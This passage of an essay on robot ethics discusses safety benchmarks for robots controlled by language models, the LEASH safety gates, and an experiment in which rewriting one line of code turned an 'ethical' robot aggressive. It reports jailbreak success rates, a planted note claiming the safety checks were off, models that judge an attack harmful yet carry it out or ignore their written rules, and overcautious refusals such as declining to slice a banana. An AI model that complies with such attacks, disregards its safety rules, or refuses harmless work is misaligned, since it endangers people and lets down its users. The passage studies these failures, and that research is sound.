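The same constitution can help one model and hinder another. On the hospital questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. This result counts against one of Sermanet and colleagues' arguments for constitutions, that a shared text gives every model the same standard.

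Some of the generated rules were odd, such as one prohibiting the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. In a live video demonstration, the model correctly rejected using a knife on a hand, but it also rejected slicing a banana, on the grounds that bananas are fragile.

### Later versions of the benchmark

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, replaced the questions with harder ones and tested the leading models of September 2025. From a written description, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting whether an action would make things safer, with a top score of 74%. When they had to recognise dangers in videos instead of text, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40 points and Claude's by 27.

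The models did worst on questions about the robot's own body. In one example, three models were told that a simple clamp could not hold an object if its weight was off-centre, and were asked to point to a good place to grip a tool. All three chose an unsafe place. Across 164 pictures, the models Jindal and colleagues tested broke such constraints in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the robot itself, generally did worse throughout the benchmark. Extra training on constraints produced models that outperformed all the others on these questions.

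Another task more closely resembles the example of the woman walking towards the stove. The models were given short generated videos of accidents and had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the human raters'. However, the model had the whole clip to work from, and a robot has to decide before the accident happens. The same accuracy in real time would be enough for a rescue with six seconds to spare.

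Google DeepMind added two more tests in 2026. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada announced in July, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests from the action model and asks a person for help when it is unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which followed in November, uses 1,500 prompts to try to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the model that now supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for its predecessor. UA.News gives 98.8% and 73.5%. The improvement is large in both reports, but roughly 8 to 18 of the 1,500 prompts would still succeed, and an attacker could use any of them.

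### Judging a scene and acting in it

Most ASIMOV questions test a model's judgement about a described or drawn scene, not its conduct, because no robot moves. A model that correctly judges an action to be harmful may still take it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 often called an attack harmful when asked separately, but that telling it the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate.

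Robots run by language models often fail to refuse hazardous instructions in tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers two tests in simulated homes. Agents refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions in SafeAgentBench, and even models that were good at perceiving hazards almost never refused in AGENTSAFE. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) likewise concludes that many agents notice dangers but fail to plan around them. These results come from older models, but *Refuses in chat, complies with arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) still found that a language model's refusals in chat do not carry over when it controls a robot.

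One likely reason is that a benchmark question asking whether an instruction is undesirable alerts the model to a possible problem. A robot carrying a cup of milk across a table gets no such hint and has to detect the power strip in its way by itself. Bringsjord's layered system also depended on detecting problems without a hint.

Some of DeepMind's newer figures measure how robots behave. Gemini Robotics 2.5 reviews the robot's reasoning while the robot acts, and Infobae reports that safe task completion rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people.

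### A separate checker

Sermanet and colleagues proposed a physically independent "safety brain" that would hold the constitution and check every command from the main model before it reached the robot's body. They did not build it, but they tested the check on seven commands that attackers had obtained from a self-driving system, such as hitting a pedestrian or driving off a bridge. The model caught all seven with several of the constitutions, and also with no constitution when its prompt told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the scene was real. The test included no harmless commands, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

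*RoboSafe* (2025) describes another separate checker, which applies executable safety logic to agents in a household simulator. The most informative test so far is *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used a real robot arm as well as simulation. It gave six language models 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones, though not every model did both kinds. A robot might have to carry a drink around a laptop, refuse to put a phone in water, or stop lowering a knife into a basket when a hand enters it. It also had to ignore a note that safety checks were off and remember that the user was allergic to pears. The physical tests used silicone knives, fake liquids and a mannequin.

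LEASH gives the planning model 13 written safety rules and adds three gates that apply the same rules. A task gate checks the request and the camera images, and can cancel the task. An action gate checks each proposed action. A commit gate pauses the robot just before it opens its gripper or pours something. Each gate gets a safety score between 0 and 1 from a fast decision model, and blocks the step unless the score is above a threshold. If a step is blocked, the planner has to find another way or stop. In one simulated task, the action gate rejected a route that carried a cup of water over a laptop, and the planner chose a route around the laptop.

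The threshold is 0.5 for the task and action gates but only 0.3 for the commit gate, so the most lenient check applies to the steps that are hardest to undo. Zhu and colleagues do not explain this choice.

| Model | Simulated runs with harm: alone | With LEASH | Physical runs with harm: alone | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
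| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

"Harm" is defined broadly here to include situations that would probably have caused damage if nobody had intervened and, in some tasks, just trying to pick up the dangerous object. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried milk over a power strip.

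It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the gates, because the models working alone had no written rules either. Zhu and colleagues considered it too expensive to test each part separately, so they studied their logs instead. In simulation, the task gate blocked about half of the unsafe requests. The planners had read the rules, and at least GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest. They might have refused the first half too if the gate had let those requests through. A trial with the rules but no gates would be the most useful next experiment.

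The checks added less than 2% to the time for a simulated task. But a task took about four minutes on average even without them, so a robot controlled this way could not reach the stove in six seconds. Fast controllers below the language model would help, but they would also carry out more actions between checks.

With LEASH, the four safest models on the physical arm behaved as intended in 11 of the 13 tasks. The exceptions were the two tasks with a person's hand on the table, where the robot had to move a cleaver around the hand or put a small knife down beside it. The robot often failed to start, or it left the knife far from the hand. A care robot does most of its work close to people, so this caution could limit its usefulness, even though stopping is sensible when a cleaver is near a hand.

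### Coverage without proof

A language model can respond sensibly to hazards that no programmer listed, which none of the older designs could do to the same extent. However, while Bremner and colleagues could prove that their robot's choices followed its rules, nobody can do this for a large language model that takes in camera images and ordinary prose. A governor also cannot skip a rule in its database, whereas Zhu and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Argon seemed to ignore the written rules in some simulated runs.

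Without a proof, engineers have to rely on test results, and a few successes are weak evidence. A robot that causes harm in one run out of five has about a 5% chance of completing 13 independent runs without causing any harm. GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs with LEASH, which is better evidence, but those runs repeat 92 tasks three times each, and many of the tasks differ only in the objects on the table.

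More layers of protection can compensate for some of this. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because none of them is a perfect barrier. The layers help most when they fail for different reasons. LEASH's gates and planner use different models but rely on the same rules and camera images, so a missing rule or a hidden object can make them all fail at once.

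A better combination would put a small, verified controller underneath the language model to enforce the few limits that engineers can state exactly, such as a maximum speed near people. The language model would handle the rest. GRACE is similar in that it keeps its moral rules outside the language model.

A controller of that kind can only slow or stop the robot. Whether the tea robot went to the woman at the stove would still depend on the language model's unproved judgement, about which current tests give little information. In all of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the danger comes from the robot's own actions, so a robot that never moved would cause no harm in any of them.

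## Who sets the rules, and what happens when they are changed

Anyone who can change a robot's rules to make it safer can also change them to make it dangerous. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield showed how little work this takes, using two Nao robots and a version of the ethical layer from their rescue trials.

### The two-button game

They start from the shell game, a street swindle in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Suppose the player has a robot assistant, Walter, whose X-ray vision lets it see the ball. Walter can then point to the right cup whenever the player reaches for a wrong one.

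In the laboratory version, two spots on the floor served as buttons. Only one was correct in each trial, and the experimenters told the robot which. The proxy human was not told, and set off towards one of them. About once per second, the robot worked out which button the proxy human was heading for and compared five options: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It assumed that the proxy human would go wherever the robot pointed.

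The researchers ran three versions of the program, which differed in a single line of code:

| Version | Proxy human heads for the correct button | Proxy human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the correct button, and the proxy human changes course |
| Competitive | Robot goes to the correct button itself and blocks the proxy human | Robot goes to the correct button itself |
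| Aggressive | Robot points to the wrong button, and the proxy human changes course | Robot does nothing |

The published plots show three runs of each case, 18 in all. These are enough to establish that the altered programs work, but the aggressive version succeeded partly because the proxy human followed every gesture the robot made. A person who lost twice by following the robot's advice would probably stop taking it. Occasional bad advice would be harder to detect, and Vanderelst and Winfield expect a dishonest manufacturer to choose something subtler than their demonstration.

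### Does the danger come from the ethical layer?

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a robot needs the same abilities to behave ethically as it does to behave unethically. To help people, it has to predict what its actions will do to them and know what they want. The same knowledge would let it harm them, and the better it understands them, the more harm it could do. Vanderelst and Winfield consider robots with explicit ethics "uniquely vulnerable" to attack because a few rules control so much of their behaviour.

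The competitive robot is weak evidence for this. A robot that knows which button is right and has the goal of pressing it needs no model of anybody's wishes, so it could behave much the same without an ethical layer. The aggressive robot needs information about what would be bad for the person and how to influence them, and its ethical layer supplied both.

However, other robots have such models too. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk, and its planner already tries to avoid hitting them, whether or not anyone calls that an ethical rule. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that a robot without explicit ethics is far harder to turn into a weapon, but they did not test one. The tests of robot constitutions give some evidence against their claim, because a prompt to treat good as bad reversed many of Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements even when it had no constitution. The danger seems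 to come from any system that can tell what is good for people and has a goal that somebody else can change.

Explicit rules do show an attacker where to look, but they also help defenders, who can read an altered rule and see what it does. That is much harder with the altered weights of a neural network. The experimenters already had full access to the robot's software. An attacker with that access could replace the whole program, so the experiment shows only how easy the change is after a break-in.

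### Safeguards

Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three ways a robot's ethics could go wrong after it leaves the laboratory. One is that a manufacturer might secretly program it to exploit its users. They know of no technical remedy for this, and rely on standards and the fear of a scandal like the one over Volkswagen's diesel emissions in 2015. The example is not very reassuring, because fear of scandal did not stop Volkswagen.

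An owner or technician might also choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. The proposed remedy is to have no adjustable settings. Finally, attackers might rewrite the rules, possibly for a whole fleet of cars at once. Strong encryption would make this harder, and so would a secure server that must confirm the rules before the robot uses them.

In the 2016 preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, the whole robot shuts down if the server does not confirm the rules. In the 2018 version, the robot turns off only its ethical rules and keeps running. That would let an attacker who could not forge the rules remove them by cutting the connection, and the tea robot would keep making tea while the woman walked to the stove. Shutting down the whole robot avoids this but would be dangerous in a moving car, so a car should check its rules before it sets off. Vanderelst and Winfield accept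 that determined attackers might steal the keys, and conclude that engineering cannot solve the problem without regulation.

### Choosing the code

If a robot has no adjustable settings, its owner cannot make it cruel, but somebody else has to choose its ethics. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, name users, manufacturers and regulators as candidates and leave the choice open. The contributors to a joint paper by machine ethicists, Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, give several different answers:

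- **The user, within limits.** Adam Poulsen describes a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering, but takes control back if the user is about to hit something.
- **The law.** Alejandro Rosas thinks that the law should settle dilemmas in which people's rights conflict, such as those a driverless car may face, and that the car should simply comply.
- **Ethicists.** Michael and Susan Anderson would rely on the cases on which ethicists agree, as they do in GenEth.
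- **The public.** Winfield would hold a public consultation before anyone put such robots to use.

Suppose an elderly person asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. The robot's response depends on whose rules it follows. Poulsen ranks wellbeing above pleasure, which suggests refusing. The Andersons would have the robot follow the doctor's instructions, which might include reporting heavy drinking. The philosopher Erica Neely says the right response depends on the robot's job. If the person took the robot in to look after their health, it should probably refuse. If it only fetches things, it should bring the wine, just as a mechanical grabber would. If the person is dying, the comfort may matter more than the harm. Neely's answer is the most useful, because it takes into account what the person agreed to when they accepted the robot.

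None of these groups should write the whole code. The manufacturer wants to sell robots, and the owner may not be the person in the robot's care. A nursing home could save on staff by having its robots discourage residents from calling a nurse. Legislators can forbid that, but they cannot know how often a particular resident wants to be reminded about their medicine. Arkin's governor already divided its rules in a suitable way. Changing its constraints based on the laws of war required two-key permission, while the rules of engagement could be changed for each mission. A care robot could have legal limits that nobody in the house can alter, and preferences that the person it looks after can. Poulsen reports that a study with 102 participants found a robot that adapts to its user's values acceptable, though people might judge such a robot differently after living with it.

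### What people expect of a robot

A public consultation would have to establish what people want from robots, and their answers vary with small changes in the question. In a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues, a runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill the four miners on board. A repairman or a repair robot can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, compare the results with those of a follow-up in which 199 people took part online:

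| Experiment | Who decides | Called diverting the train wrong | Called not diverting it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Human | 49% | 15% |
| 2015 | Robot | 13% | 30% |
| Follow-up | Human or robot | 36% | 16% |

In 2015, people seemed to expect the robot, but not the human, to sacrifice one miner to save four. This difference disappeared in the follow-up, which changed the story so that hitting the single miner slows the train, making his death a means of saving the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, blame averaged 41.6 for diverting the train and 21.5 for not diverting it, with no significant difference between the human and the robot. Going by the published test statistic, whether the agent diverted the train explains only about 8% of the variation in blame, so people disagreed a great deal.

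With about 50 people in each group, the follow-up could have missed a modest difference between humans and robots, but probably not one as large as in 2015. It is less clear why the difference disappeared. Scheutz and Malle point out that readers could have understood the 2015 story in either way, and that the new story put more stress on saving lives. The order of the questions also mattered. When people judged the robot first, 33% called its decision to divert the train wrong, compared with 24% when they had just judged a human.

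A robot's appearance may also affect how people blame it. In another experiment by Malle and colleagues, people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for leaving the train alone, but blamed a humanoid robot more for diverting it, as they did a human. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018) used the same dilemma and three from everyday life. At the University of Freiburg, thirty students each talked to Immanuel, a robotic head that an experimenter secretly controlled. It told them what four of its "colleagues" had done, and they rated the blame from 0 to 100. Each student heard only one of the two endings to each story.

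| What the robot did | Median blame | What it could have done instead | Median blame | Students who preferred the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lied to an elderly man to make him exercise | 35 | Not lied | 10 | 16 of 30 |
| Let a child watch a film the parent had forbidden | 80 | Obeyed the parent | 0 | 2 of 30 |
| Gave a cashier's mistaken overpayment to an orphanage | 70 | Returned the money | 0 | 3 of 30 |
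| Diverted the train to save four miners | 30 | Let them die | 50 | 24 of 30 |

Only the differences for the film and the money were statistically significant after correction for testing four dilemmas. The train result therefore did not repeat the earlier finding about humanoid robots, but a sample this small could easily miss a real difference.

Wächter and Lindner also added up the median blame for robots that follow different ethical theories. A utilitarian robot got 215 points, a robot that follows familiar rules such as "do not lie" got 60, and one that follows a ranking of values got as few as 40. They concluded that utilitarian calculation is a poor choice for companion robots. That conclusion depends on their assumption that a utilitarian robot would show the film to please the child and give the money to the orphanage because more people live there. If the robot also counted the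 parent's loss of trust and the harm to the cashier, who has to repay the money, it might choose differently in both cases, which would lower its total to 65. The low score for the ranking of values is to be expected, because they derived the ranking from the same blame ratings.

The students' near-agreement about the film and the money is more useful, because a household robot will face cases like the film more often than trolley problems. A code for everyday care may therefore be easier to agree on than the trolley debates suggest, although the students were evenly divided about the lie.

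### The case against moral machines

Some critics would prefer that nobody had to choose a moral code for machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that a machine can work where lives are at stake without making moral decisions. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, but leaves the operator to decide what to do. Similarly, a therapy dog needs training to be safe around patients, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

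Van Wynsberghe and Robbins regard preventing harm as a matter of safety, which engineers already handle with guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors. In their view, calling a robot "moral" adds nothing and may lead people to believe that it cares about them. If a machine is too complex to predict, its designers can limit where it works. Nobody could predict the next move of the Go program AlphaGo, but it could do no harm because it acted only on a Go board. They also find it inconsistent to say that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and then to promise that people will trust them. They argue that there is no agreed standard for judging whether machines reason better than people about morality, and that people who handed over their moral decisions might lose the skill of making them. They called for a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly reason ethically.

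Winfield replied in 2019 that the moratorium was premature because commercial development had not started. Formosa and Ryan give a more substantial answer, agreeing that a toaster only has to be safe but arguing that safety is not enough in three kinds of case. First, a robot that only avoids causing harm will not pull a drowning person out of a river. Second, a robot nurse with too little medicine has to decide whose safety comes first. Third, safety can conflict with other values, as when a patient refuses treatment. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, the philosopher Fabio Fossa imagines a very weak but clear-headed patient who decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her, gently and without injuring her. Many people would say that the robot wrongs her even though it is safe.

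The argument from rescue is weaker than it looks, because a designer could build in a fixed response to someone falling into a river and call it a safety feature. Winfield described his robots to Create Digital as "safety plus". But in his reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, he rejected the idea that such robots are merely safer. He argued that the intention behind an act makes it ethical and that the designers have good intentions even though the robot has none, a standard that would also make an airbag ethical.

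Fossa's example is harder to handle with a safety feature, because the right response depends on whether the patient has made a decision or is confused. But nobody has to settle this within seconds, so the robot could stop and call a nurse. The case for explicit ethics is therefore strongest when values conflict and no human has time to decide. This is true of the woman at the stove, since she may be in danger or on her way to turn it off, and the robot has six seconds. Formosa and Ryan include a similar condition, but they expect it to apply more widely, for example to driverless cars in emergencies.

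### Why Winfield changed his mind twice

Winfield's first change of mind, from thinking ethical robots impossible to trying to build one, was gradual. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he credited his colleague Michael Fisher with persuading him and argued that roboticists had a duty to try to build moral machines. In a 2016 Robohub post also called *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, he still believed the benefits far outweighed the risks, and that there might be no alternative for driverless cars.

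By February 2018 he was no longer sure. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he wrote that the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raised serious doubts about using ethical robots in safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, even with strong regulation. Both versions of the paper report the same experiments, so no new experimental result explains the change. He now took the threat of hacking more seriously and doubted that an authentication server would stop it.

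His doubts concern real-world use. He continued to defend the research as a way to find out whether a machine can model moral behaviour at all. A laboratory robot can help answer that question without being connected to anything an attacker would want. If such robots ever became practical, he would require tougher testing and closer oversight than for other robots.

### Is an "ethical zombie" ethical?

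In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), Winfield again called his robot an "ethical zombie". It cannot choose how to behave, but he told Elektor Magazine that "being programmed to behave ethically does not mean you are not ethical". The Andersons consider the lack of choice an advantage, because they do not want machines that can act unethically, and they want the people who designed and built the machines to be blamed for any harm.

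The robot protects the person it keeps away from the hole whether or not it could have chosen otherwise. In that sense its conduct can be ethical. Moor wrote of machines with "built-in virtue" even at the simpler, implicit level. He added that machines can also have a built-in vice, such as a virus-infected computer that sends spam.

Choice does matter for praise and blame. If the helpful Nao deserved praise for pointing to the right button, the aggressive one would deserve blame for pointing to the wrong one. But anyone who knew about the altered line of code would blame the person who altered it. The Freiburg students had no such information about the babysitting robot, and they gave it a median of 80 out of 100 points of blame. A manufacturer could exploit this by letting its robots take the blame for rules its staff wrote.
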